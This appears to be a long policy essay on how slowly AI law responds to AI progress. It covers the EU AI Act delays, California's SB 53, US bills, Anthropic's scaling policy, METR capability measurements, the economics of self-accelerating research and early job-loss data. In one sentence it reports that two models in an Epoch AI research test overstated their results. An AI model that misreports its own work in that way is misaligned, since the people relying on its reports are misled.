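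The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by how risky their uses were and had no chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The European Parliament and national governments added one during negotiations. The slow process helped here, because a law passed within a year would have missed the systems that soon caused the most concern.

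The final text appeared in July 2024, but its parts apply at different times. The current dates in the table come from *AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Current date | Years after the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged | 3.8 |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged | 4.3 |
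| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 | 6.6 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 | 7.3 |

Lawmakers postponed the last two dates in mid-2026, through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. One reason was that companies still lacked the technical standards that set out how to comply. The Commission had asked two standards bodies for these in May 2023. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended one in August 2025, and the first standard came out in October 2026. By then the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

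The postponement helped companies that were not ready, but people applying for jobs or loans must wait another 16 months for the Act's protections. The delay did not satisfy critics of the law either. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, that the changes were mostly cosmetic, and that the EU had only given itself more time.

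In the same amendment, lawmakers responded much more quickly to AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban on these systems took effect on December 2, 2026, about six months after lawmakers adopted it. The harm was easy to understand, and they could add a ninth item to a list of banned practices instead of designing a new system of rules.

### California's two attempts

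California moved faster but needed two attempts. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting in part that it did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they published their final report in June 2025.

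Wiener had introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in January 2025. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. That was a year after its introduction, and about 23 months after the introduction of the bill that failed. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, but it does not let the state stop a release.

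The case supports the incremental approach in one respect, because legislators listened to objections, gathered evidence and passed a law that companies could follow. But they took only two years partly because they asked much less of the companies. A law that gave officials the power to test and block models would probably have taken longer, because the state would have had to hire people able to do the testing.

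### Congress in December 2026

Congress has moved more slowly. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Senate proposals ranged from an AI "kill switch" to a ban on superintelligence. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of them.

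New evidence changed some people's minds during the year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier written that much stronger rules should wait for stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September he called for a slowdown in AI development. In November he went further and outlined a federal law with mandatory testing and limits on how far AI may speed up its own development, though *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejects a complete pause. In Congress, however, the response lag continues after members are persuaded.

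By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
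| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government staff inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for a model's unintended actions, possible limits on the growth of capabilities |

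The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed. If Congress had passed it on the first day of 2027, they would have applied from July 2028. It will take longer than that, because bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. Over 18 months, the abilities that worry legislators would grow about 2.8-fold if they doubled every 12 months, and about 23-fold if they doubled every four months.

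The draft partly addresses this problem by giving the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. Congress can also legislate quickly when it has to, as it did for unemployment benefits in March 2020. But the 18 months are mostly for building an organization, including training inspectors, and passing the law faster would not shorten that work.

In September 2026 a British parliamentary committee called for an AI bill. Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that agreement on international principles should come first. Britain plans to seek that agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027. An agreement would ease the fear that strict rules at home merely send developers abroad. But if the bill has to wait for a G20 summit late in 2027, Parliament is unlikely to begin work on it before 2028.

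### Deciding in advance

AI companies have tried to shorten the lag with if-then commitments, which are promises to apply a stated safeguard, or to stop, once an AI system shows a stated capability. Like automatic unemployment benefits, these measures are decided before the problem appears. They also offer a compromise to people who disagree about the danger, since those who doubt that a capability will arrive soon lose little by agreeing to a safeguard for it.

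Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Most of these frameworks remain voluntary.

Anthropic's rule on biological and chemical weapons shows how the parts fit together:

1. **Threshold.** A model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
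2. **Test.** Staff measure what the model knows, and researchers may study whether it helps people do real laboratory work.
3. **Safeguard.** Anthropic adds filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and tighter security against theft of the model.
4. **Pause.** If the safeguard is not ready, Anthropic does not train or release the model.

The first three steps worked fairly well. Anthropic turned on the stricter safeguards in May 2025, although it wasn't certain its models had reached the threshold that required them. Anthropic (2026) says that the policy pushed it to build better filters, and that it could afford them.

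Anthropic no longer makes the promise in the fourth step unconditionally. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also expected that some safeguards for more powerful models might be impossible for one company to build. For example, a RAND study had found that nobody could yet protect a model against the most capable spy agencies.

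The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. It requires the company to delay a highly capable model in two cases. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can show that the risk is contained. If competitors will soon have one and all of them have strong safeguards, it must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

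GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about these limits is better than retaining promises Anthropic would not follow, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Both points seem right. The revision removes much of what made the original promise useful, because an outsider can no longer predict from a test result whether Anthropic will stop.

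### Tests that finish too late

An if-then commitment works only if a test detects the capability before it can do harm. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

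The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has been even harder to apply. Anthropic would meet it if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also meet it if the pace of AI progress doubled, probably because of automated research, and this was likely to lead to further acceleration. If developers normally achieve the equivalent of a 9-fold increase in computing power each year, doubling the pace would mean achieving two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

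In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said the acceleration was less than twofold. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, thinks progress has crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

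On November 10, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive drafts of the filing. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

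Acting on a forecast is sensible when evidence arrives slowly, but it makes the decision harder for others to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might have helped other developers move faster. A legislator who wanted to act on that evidence would have had to trust a company's summary of it.

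### The time between tests

Even a good test does not help between runs. The first version of the policy required Anthropic to run its tests at least every three months. Anthropic (2026) admits in its public history of the policy that it once finished three days late. It then lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one had led staff to rush the tests instead of improving them. Trading frequency for thoroughness is reasonable when models change slowly, but when they change quickly, the results may apply to a model that the company has already replaced.

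Anthropic now publishes a broad risk report every three to six months, and each may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. A model that staff start using the day after that cutoff could therefore be in use for almost seven months before a report covers it. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis sooner if it decides that a model is significantly riskier than earlier ones, but this depends on Anthropic noticing the added risk.

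Outside review adds more time. METR published its findings about the models of July 15 on November 5, 113 days later. By then, Anthropic had released at least one newer model.

A company that tests every few months also relies on the gradual-change premise, because it implicitly assumes that nothing important changes abruptly between tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

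### Thresholds that move

Anthropic added its threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and redefined it in February, April and July 2026. Some changes made the threshold clearer. For instance, the February wording could have meant either faster AI progress or more productive researchers, and the April version specified faster progress.

The July change matters more. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made research much faster than it would otherwise be, but other obstacles grew enough to keep overall progress constant. It argued that the threshold should capture the start of a process in which AI progress keeps speeding itself up, and that a constant pace gives little reason to expect such a process.

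The argument is plausible, but the new wording took effect one week before July 15, the date covered by the next risk report. Someone who distrusted Anthropic could say that it changed the threshold just as it was about to reach it. The declaration of November 10 is good evidence against that reading, because a company determined to avoid the threshold could have rewritten it again. Still, people outside the company should not have to infer its motives. Requiring an independent body to approve the rule would avoid this problem, but it would make corrections slower.

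Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. Its plan calls for complete records of its AI development, ambitious security research, more tests of its models' behavior and outside review of its risk reports. It nevertheless announced a delay on November 30. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could keep up. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the next model would come out six weeks late, in January, and that more than 100 employees would move to safety work.

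Six weeks is a long time in this industry, and Anthropic deserves credit for the delay. But its managers seem to have chosen it rather than followed a rule that required it. If-then commitments were supposed to make such decisions depend less on who is in charge and how close the competition is.

### Acting under existing law

Defenders of incremental regulation reply that governments can act without an AI law. Fraud is illegal whether or not the criminal uses a chatbot, and agencies already regulate medicines, aircraft and banks. In December 2023 the U.S. Federal Trade Commission used its general power over unfair business practices to ban the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. The agency alleged that the system had wrongly flagged thousands of customers as likely shoplifters or troublemakers.

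An agency that uses its existing powers doesn't have to wait for a new law, but it still has to find the harm and prove its case. Rite Aid used facial recognition in its stores from 2012 to 2020, and the Federal Trade Commission's ban came more than three years after the company stopped. The European Commission considers existing law useful but insufficient for AI, partly because people often cannot find out why a system made a decision about them, which makes it hard to show that the decision was unfair.

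A determined administration can act in weeks, rather than the years a statute would take. Hashim and colleagues write that the Trump administration already practices, in effect, the pre-release approval that the MONITOR Act would require. In early December 2026, a White House group gave leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. However, a later president can drop such a policy just as quickly, and companies may challenge it in court if Congress has not clearly authorized it.

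Defenders also warn that rules based on thin evidence are hard to remove once agencies, auditors and companies have organized themselves around them. The EU's experience partly supports this. Lawmakers were able to amend the AI Act before its main rules applied, but they found it easier to change the dates than the substance.

Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to reverse, which suggests that some rules need less evidence than others. A duty to report incidents imposes little burden and produces evidence even if legislators have misjudged the risk. A mistaken order to halt one model for a month delays its developer by a month. Legislators have more reason to wait for evidence before writing detailed technical requirements, because those may suit only the systems that exist at the time. The emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act are reversible and impose little burden, but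 an official could use them in time only if a test had already revealed the danger.

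## How fast AI capability is advancing, and whether it could speed up

An 18-month wait before a law applies may be harmless or disastrous, depending on how much AI improves in the meantime. Smooth progress can still be fast, and a pace that is manageable today can increase. The evidence up to November 2026 suggests that AI is improving smoothly and quickly across most kinds of written work. Progress has also recently sped up on tasks that a computer can check. Nobody knows yet whether this speed-up will cause further speed-ups.

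### A rising tide in ordinary work

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of whether AI capability advances smoothly, in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They started from the U.S. government's list of the tasks in each occupation and kept those where a language model might save at least 10 percent of the time. They had an AI model turn each task into a short, realistic assignment, then collected answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager could use the answer without edits.

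The data contain 60,845 ratings of answers to 6,648 tasks. Across all models, 60 percent of answers were at least minimally sufficient, 50 percent were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 percent were better.

To judge smoothness, the researchers measured how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. They fitted the equation

log-odds of success = a + b · log₁₀(T),

where T is the time a person needs for the task, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Better models have a higher a. If b is steeply negative, models nearly always succeed at short tasks and nearly always fail at long ones, with a narrow band in between. As models improve, this band moves toward longer tasks, and the workers in its path see AI go from useless to reliable in a short time. Mertens and colleagues call this a crashing wave. If b is close to zero,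 success rises a little on everything at once, like a tide.

The estimated slope, b, was −0.27, so a model that succeeds at 60 percent of tasks of one length would succeed at about 53 percent of tasks ten times as long. METR's earlier data on software and research tasks gave a slope of −1.08, which would reduce 60 percent to about 34 percent. The difference probably reflects the kind of work, since one mistake can ruin a long program, but a long memo with a weak paragraph may still be usable.

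Newer models also beat older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60 percent in the spring of 2024 to more than 70 percent in the summer of 2025. If that pace continued, models would produce minimally sufficient answers for 88 to 97 percent of the tasks by 2030, and better-than-average answers for 78 to 91 percent. Mertens and colleagues consider this projection an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow. They conclude that governments have several years to prepare.

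The study covers only part of what office workers do. Each assignment was about 150 words long and contained all the necessary information, and answers could not exceed 700 words. No model had to find a missing file, question a client or keep a project going for weeks. The results also measure what AI can do rather than how much firms use it. The biggest limitation is that the newest models date from August 2025, two months before the strongest evidence of faster progress begins.

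Individual models can still jump ahead. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines one such case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. By AI Impacts' measure, eight months of progress in two is a six-month discontinuity, far below the ten years that count as moderate. The jump may also be partly temporary or overstated, since the model was probably unusually large and Anthropic may have tuned it to the company's own tests.

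### How METR measures speed

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Professionals attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
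2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human times.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the agent's time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take human professionals, not how long the AI works. It does not mean that the AI can do any two-hour job, because the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The professionals also lack an employee's knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire could do in that time.

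METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. After it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, the trend since 2024 looked like roughly tenfold growth a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a forecaster who works at METR, reports that the longest measured horizon was about five hours early in 2026 and that the older trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

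In November, METR published an update that used much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, puts the established trend at a doubling every four months and says some abilities are still improving exponentially.

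The models did worse on tasks that required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model to code by running the programs it writes and rewarding the model when they work. They can't easily do this for choosing a research direction, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was right.

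Estimates of the doubling time are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that doubling times moved by less than 10 percent, while a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may have made progress look faster than it was while models were passing through that range, but the leading models of 2026 were well beyond it.

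The length of task that models can complete can also double quickly while their success on any particular task improves only modestly. Mertens and colleagues found that the length models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's data, while the success rate on tasks of a fixed length rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Both figures describe the same progress because, when success depends little on length, a small improvement lets models reach their old success rate on much longer tasks. Over a 24-month response lag, the feasible length would grow more than 400-fold, while success on a given task would rise from 60 percent to about 76 percent. METR's doubling time is therefore a poor guide to how fast job losses might grow.

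### Benchmarks and real work

The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmark tests into one scale, so it depends less on any single set of tasks. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would have taken more than four months.

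*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no equivalent of degrees Celsius, a scale on which each step means the same amount. No one can say how much more useful a model becomes when it gains a point on a capability scale. If a model's time horizon goes from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 hours at equal intervals, progress is accelerating when counted in hours but steady when counted in doublings, so anyone claiming that progress is accelerating needs to specify the scale.

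Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a more practical objection, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI in their own work. Forecasters sometimes convert scores on the Epoch index into time horizons. Naam finds that, at an 80 percent success rate, these converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Real research is messier than a test, and METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work.

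A 33-fold gap would not by itself give institutions much time. If real-world horizons also doubled every four months, they would grow 33-fold in about 20 months, or roughly five doublings. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, AI's performance on real work could fall years behind its benchmark results. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but this kind of evidence matters most to employers and workers.

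### Most forecasters expected too little

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, and only slightly.

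Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd expected faster progress than most, but predicted that models would score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September.

The forecasting errors count against any plan that treats a cautious expert forecast as a safe upper limit on how fast AI will advance. A legislature that relied on the typical forecast of early 2025 would have expected more time than it had. Forecasters may have adjusted by now, so the errors don't prove that they are still too cautious.

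### Has progress accelerated?

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. A fourth, which tests models without outside tools, showed no speedup, but it had little data from before the possible turning point. Developers have concentrated on abilities they can check automatically, so progress on other abilities may not have sped up as much.

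METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is the most detailed look inside a company. A small team spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

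The result depends on the method of analysis. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Overall, METR judged a doubling most likely but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

The cause is even less certain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident the change was not explained by faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous reader showed that the published scores also fit a single jump, when Anthropic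 introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. That would still be a substantial acceleration, but a smaller one, because such a jump need not happen again.

Revenue is a rough check on AI progress from outside the laboratory. In an earlier post, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Growth has since slowed. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue rose by about 47 percent in the third quarter, after 144 percent in the second. Even 47 percent a quarter is about 4.7-fold a year, so customers are still paying for much more AI than before, but revenue no longer shows a clear acceleration.

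### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more. Cotra gives three reasons. First, AI progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Second, better algorithms require both researchers' work and experiments. If the two are equally important and the computing power for experiments also grows no faster than before, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Third, the easiest discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so the required speed-up keeps growing. Cotra estimates a required speed-up of about tenfold for late 2026, close to the twelvefold that some Anthropic staff report informally.

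Staff may well overestimate how much AI has raised their productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the code each engineer contributed per day rose eightfold, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that Mythos Preview is very unlikely to have made all of the employees' work four times as fast.

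In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could do the most creative part of AI research. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one.

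The test is compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, because researchers who choose the ideas themselves can still save a lot of time by having AI write the code and run the experiments. But as AI takes over more of the routine work, progress depends more on the people who decide what to try.

### When acceleration would sustain itself

AI progress has sped up while companies were adding staff and chips. A more worrying possibility is self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without growth in such outside inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when this would happen.

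Their basic model has two feedback loops. In one, existing algorithms affect how easy it is to find further improvements. In the other, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent. Acceleration sustains itself if

s + p × q > 1,

where s is the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate of new improvements, p is their effect on AI capability, and q is the effect of capability on the rate of new improvements.

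Suppose, for illustration, that s is 0.4 and p is 2. If algorithms become 1 percent more efficient, the first loop makes improvements arrive 0.4 percent faster. The same change makes AI 2 percent more capable, and if q is 0.2, this adds another 0.4 percent. The total speedup of 0.8 percent is smaller than the 1 percent gain in efficiency, so the growth rate falls. The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency takes if the first takes 12 months and no one adds people or chips.

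| q | Total strength of the loops | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 months | 15.8 months |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 9.1 months |

A small change in how much AI helps research can therefore turn slowing progress into accelerating progress, though the two would look almost the same at first. Full automation of research would not guarantee acceleration, because ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Progress could also accelerate without full automation, if AI that only assists people pushes the total above 1.

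### Nine percent against fifteen

Cunningham and colleagues apply rough real-world figures to this condition. In recent years, algorithmic efficiency has about tripled each year, and so has research effort, meaning staff and computing power for experiments. Sustaining that pace has therefore required a yearly tripling of effort. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points on the Epoch index. For acceleration to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to make the same staff and chips roughly three times as productive at research, so each point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent.

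One estimate of how much each point of AI capability actually raises productivity comes from a survey in which Anthropic engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point. At that rate, 7 more points would not quite double research effort, so keeping up the pace of progress would still take more people or chips.

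The researchers think the fourfold figure is too high, which would put the true average below 9 percent a point. But an average over that period may hide a recent rise. If the later, informal report of a twelvefold gain were as accurate as the fourfold one, productivity would have tripled between the two reports. That tripling would amount to more than 15 percent a point if models had gained fewer than about 8 points in that time. Both reports are weak evidence, and they cover only help with people's own tasks, which are only part of research. In July, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, a sign of growing dependence on AI.

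In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Previously, the most bullish of them gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The change relies heavily on METR's estimates of how much AI progress has accelerated and how much of that acceleration is due to AI, both of which METR calls very uncertain.

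### Why a speed-up might stop or stay narrow

An acceleration can sustain itself for a while and then stop, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model consists of two processes with equal costs and that AI can improve only one. Making that process 100 times cheaper reduces the total cost by just under half, and improving it further saves almost nothing. Some algorithms can also be improved only up to a limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, using the rest can gain at most a factor of two.

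Computing power may be the tightest limit on faster progress. Researchers need it to test new ideas, and some algorithms help only in very large training runs. Revenue from more capable AI can pay for more chips, which loosens this limit, but data centers and power plants take time to build. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

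The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become much better at coding, mathematics and its own training while improving slowly at work that is hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. There would then be more time for retraining and income support than the benchmarks suggest. Plans to protect people from dangerous AI would gain much less time, because breaking into computer systems depends largely on coding.

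By a rough calculation, a broad acceleration could bring forward AI's projected progress on workers' written tasks by one to two years. Mertens and colleagues based their projection on progress from spring 2024 to summer 2025, nearly the same period that METR used as its baseline. If progress on ordinary written work had sped up 1.9-fold from October 2025, models would reach the projected success rates for the start of 2030 by around the end of 2027. With a 1.4-fold speed-up, they would reach them in autumn 2028. No one has yet published ratings of enough newer models on these tasks to show which date is closer, or whether the pace has changed at all.

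## How steady AI progress could cause sudden job loss

Even if AI models reach those success rates by the end of 2027, employers may take much longer to change how they work. Many researchers expect this delay to keep job losses gradual. But employment could hold steady while AI improves and then fall abruptly, without any jump in what AI can do.

### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument for gradual effects in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to have profound effects, as electricity did, but to spread slowly. Factory owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned their buildings and routines around many small motors.

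In his slides on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates AI development and adoption into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as language models, and companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Some people then start using it, and finally organizations and laws adapt. The last two stages take time because users have to learn when the tool fails, and firms have to redesign jobs around it. Where mistakes can injure people, firms must also show that the system is safe. A more capable model does not remove all these obstacles, since a patient can still sue a hospital that relied on one.

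A 2025 guide to the essay on the pair's website, AI as Normal Technology, warns against confusing access to AI with use of it. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, less than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day. In a survey, most American doctors said they used AI, but this included tasks such as transcribing notes. About 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. These figures predate the AI agents of 2026.

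Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) later applied their argument to software engineering, where AI is furthest along and few regulations slow it down. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* divides the job into deciding what to build, building it, and checking and taking responsibility for the result. AI has mostly sped up the building. In a study of 100,000 developers that the paper cites, AI agents increased lines of code eightfold but software releases by only 30 percent. Employment of software engineers is still growing, though Federal Reserve economists estimate that it would be growing about 3 percentage points a year faster without AI.

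Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that better AI will not cause mass layoffs of engineers. Their evidence is good for firms as they operate now, but it leaves open how many people will be needed to make decisions and check work. The research they cite puts coding at anywhere from 9 to 61 percent of developers' time. If AI did all the coding, a team could produce the same software in 9 to 61 percent fewer hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect cheaper software to raise demand enough to keep engineers busy, as it has in the past. Demand is less likely to grow that much for work with a fairly fixed volume, such as preparing tax returns.

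Jobs could disappear quickly even if AI diffuses slowly, because managers can cut staff before AI is able to do the work. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21 percent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2 percent had done so because of AI they had already put in place. They see this as a sign that executives misjudge AI or use it as an excuse. In either case the workers lost their jobs, and if many executives changed their expectations at the same time, layoffs could rise quickly regardless of what AI could do.

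In 2025 the two authors also admitted that they were more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a talk Narayanan gave in July, defends their framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gives self-improving AI as an example. However, employment can fall suddenly in at least three ways without such a discontinuity.

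### What the employment data show so far

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of firms. They ranked occupations by how exposed their tasks are to language models and divided them into fifths. The August 2026 revision includes data through June 2026.

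| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6 percent |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4 percent |
| Ages 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | −11 percent |
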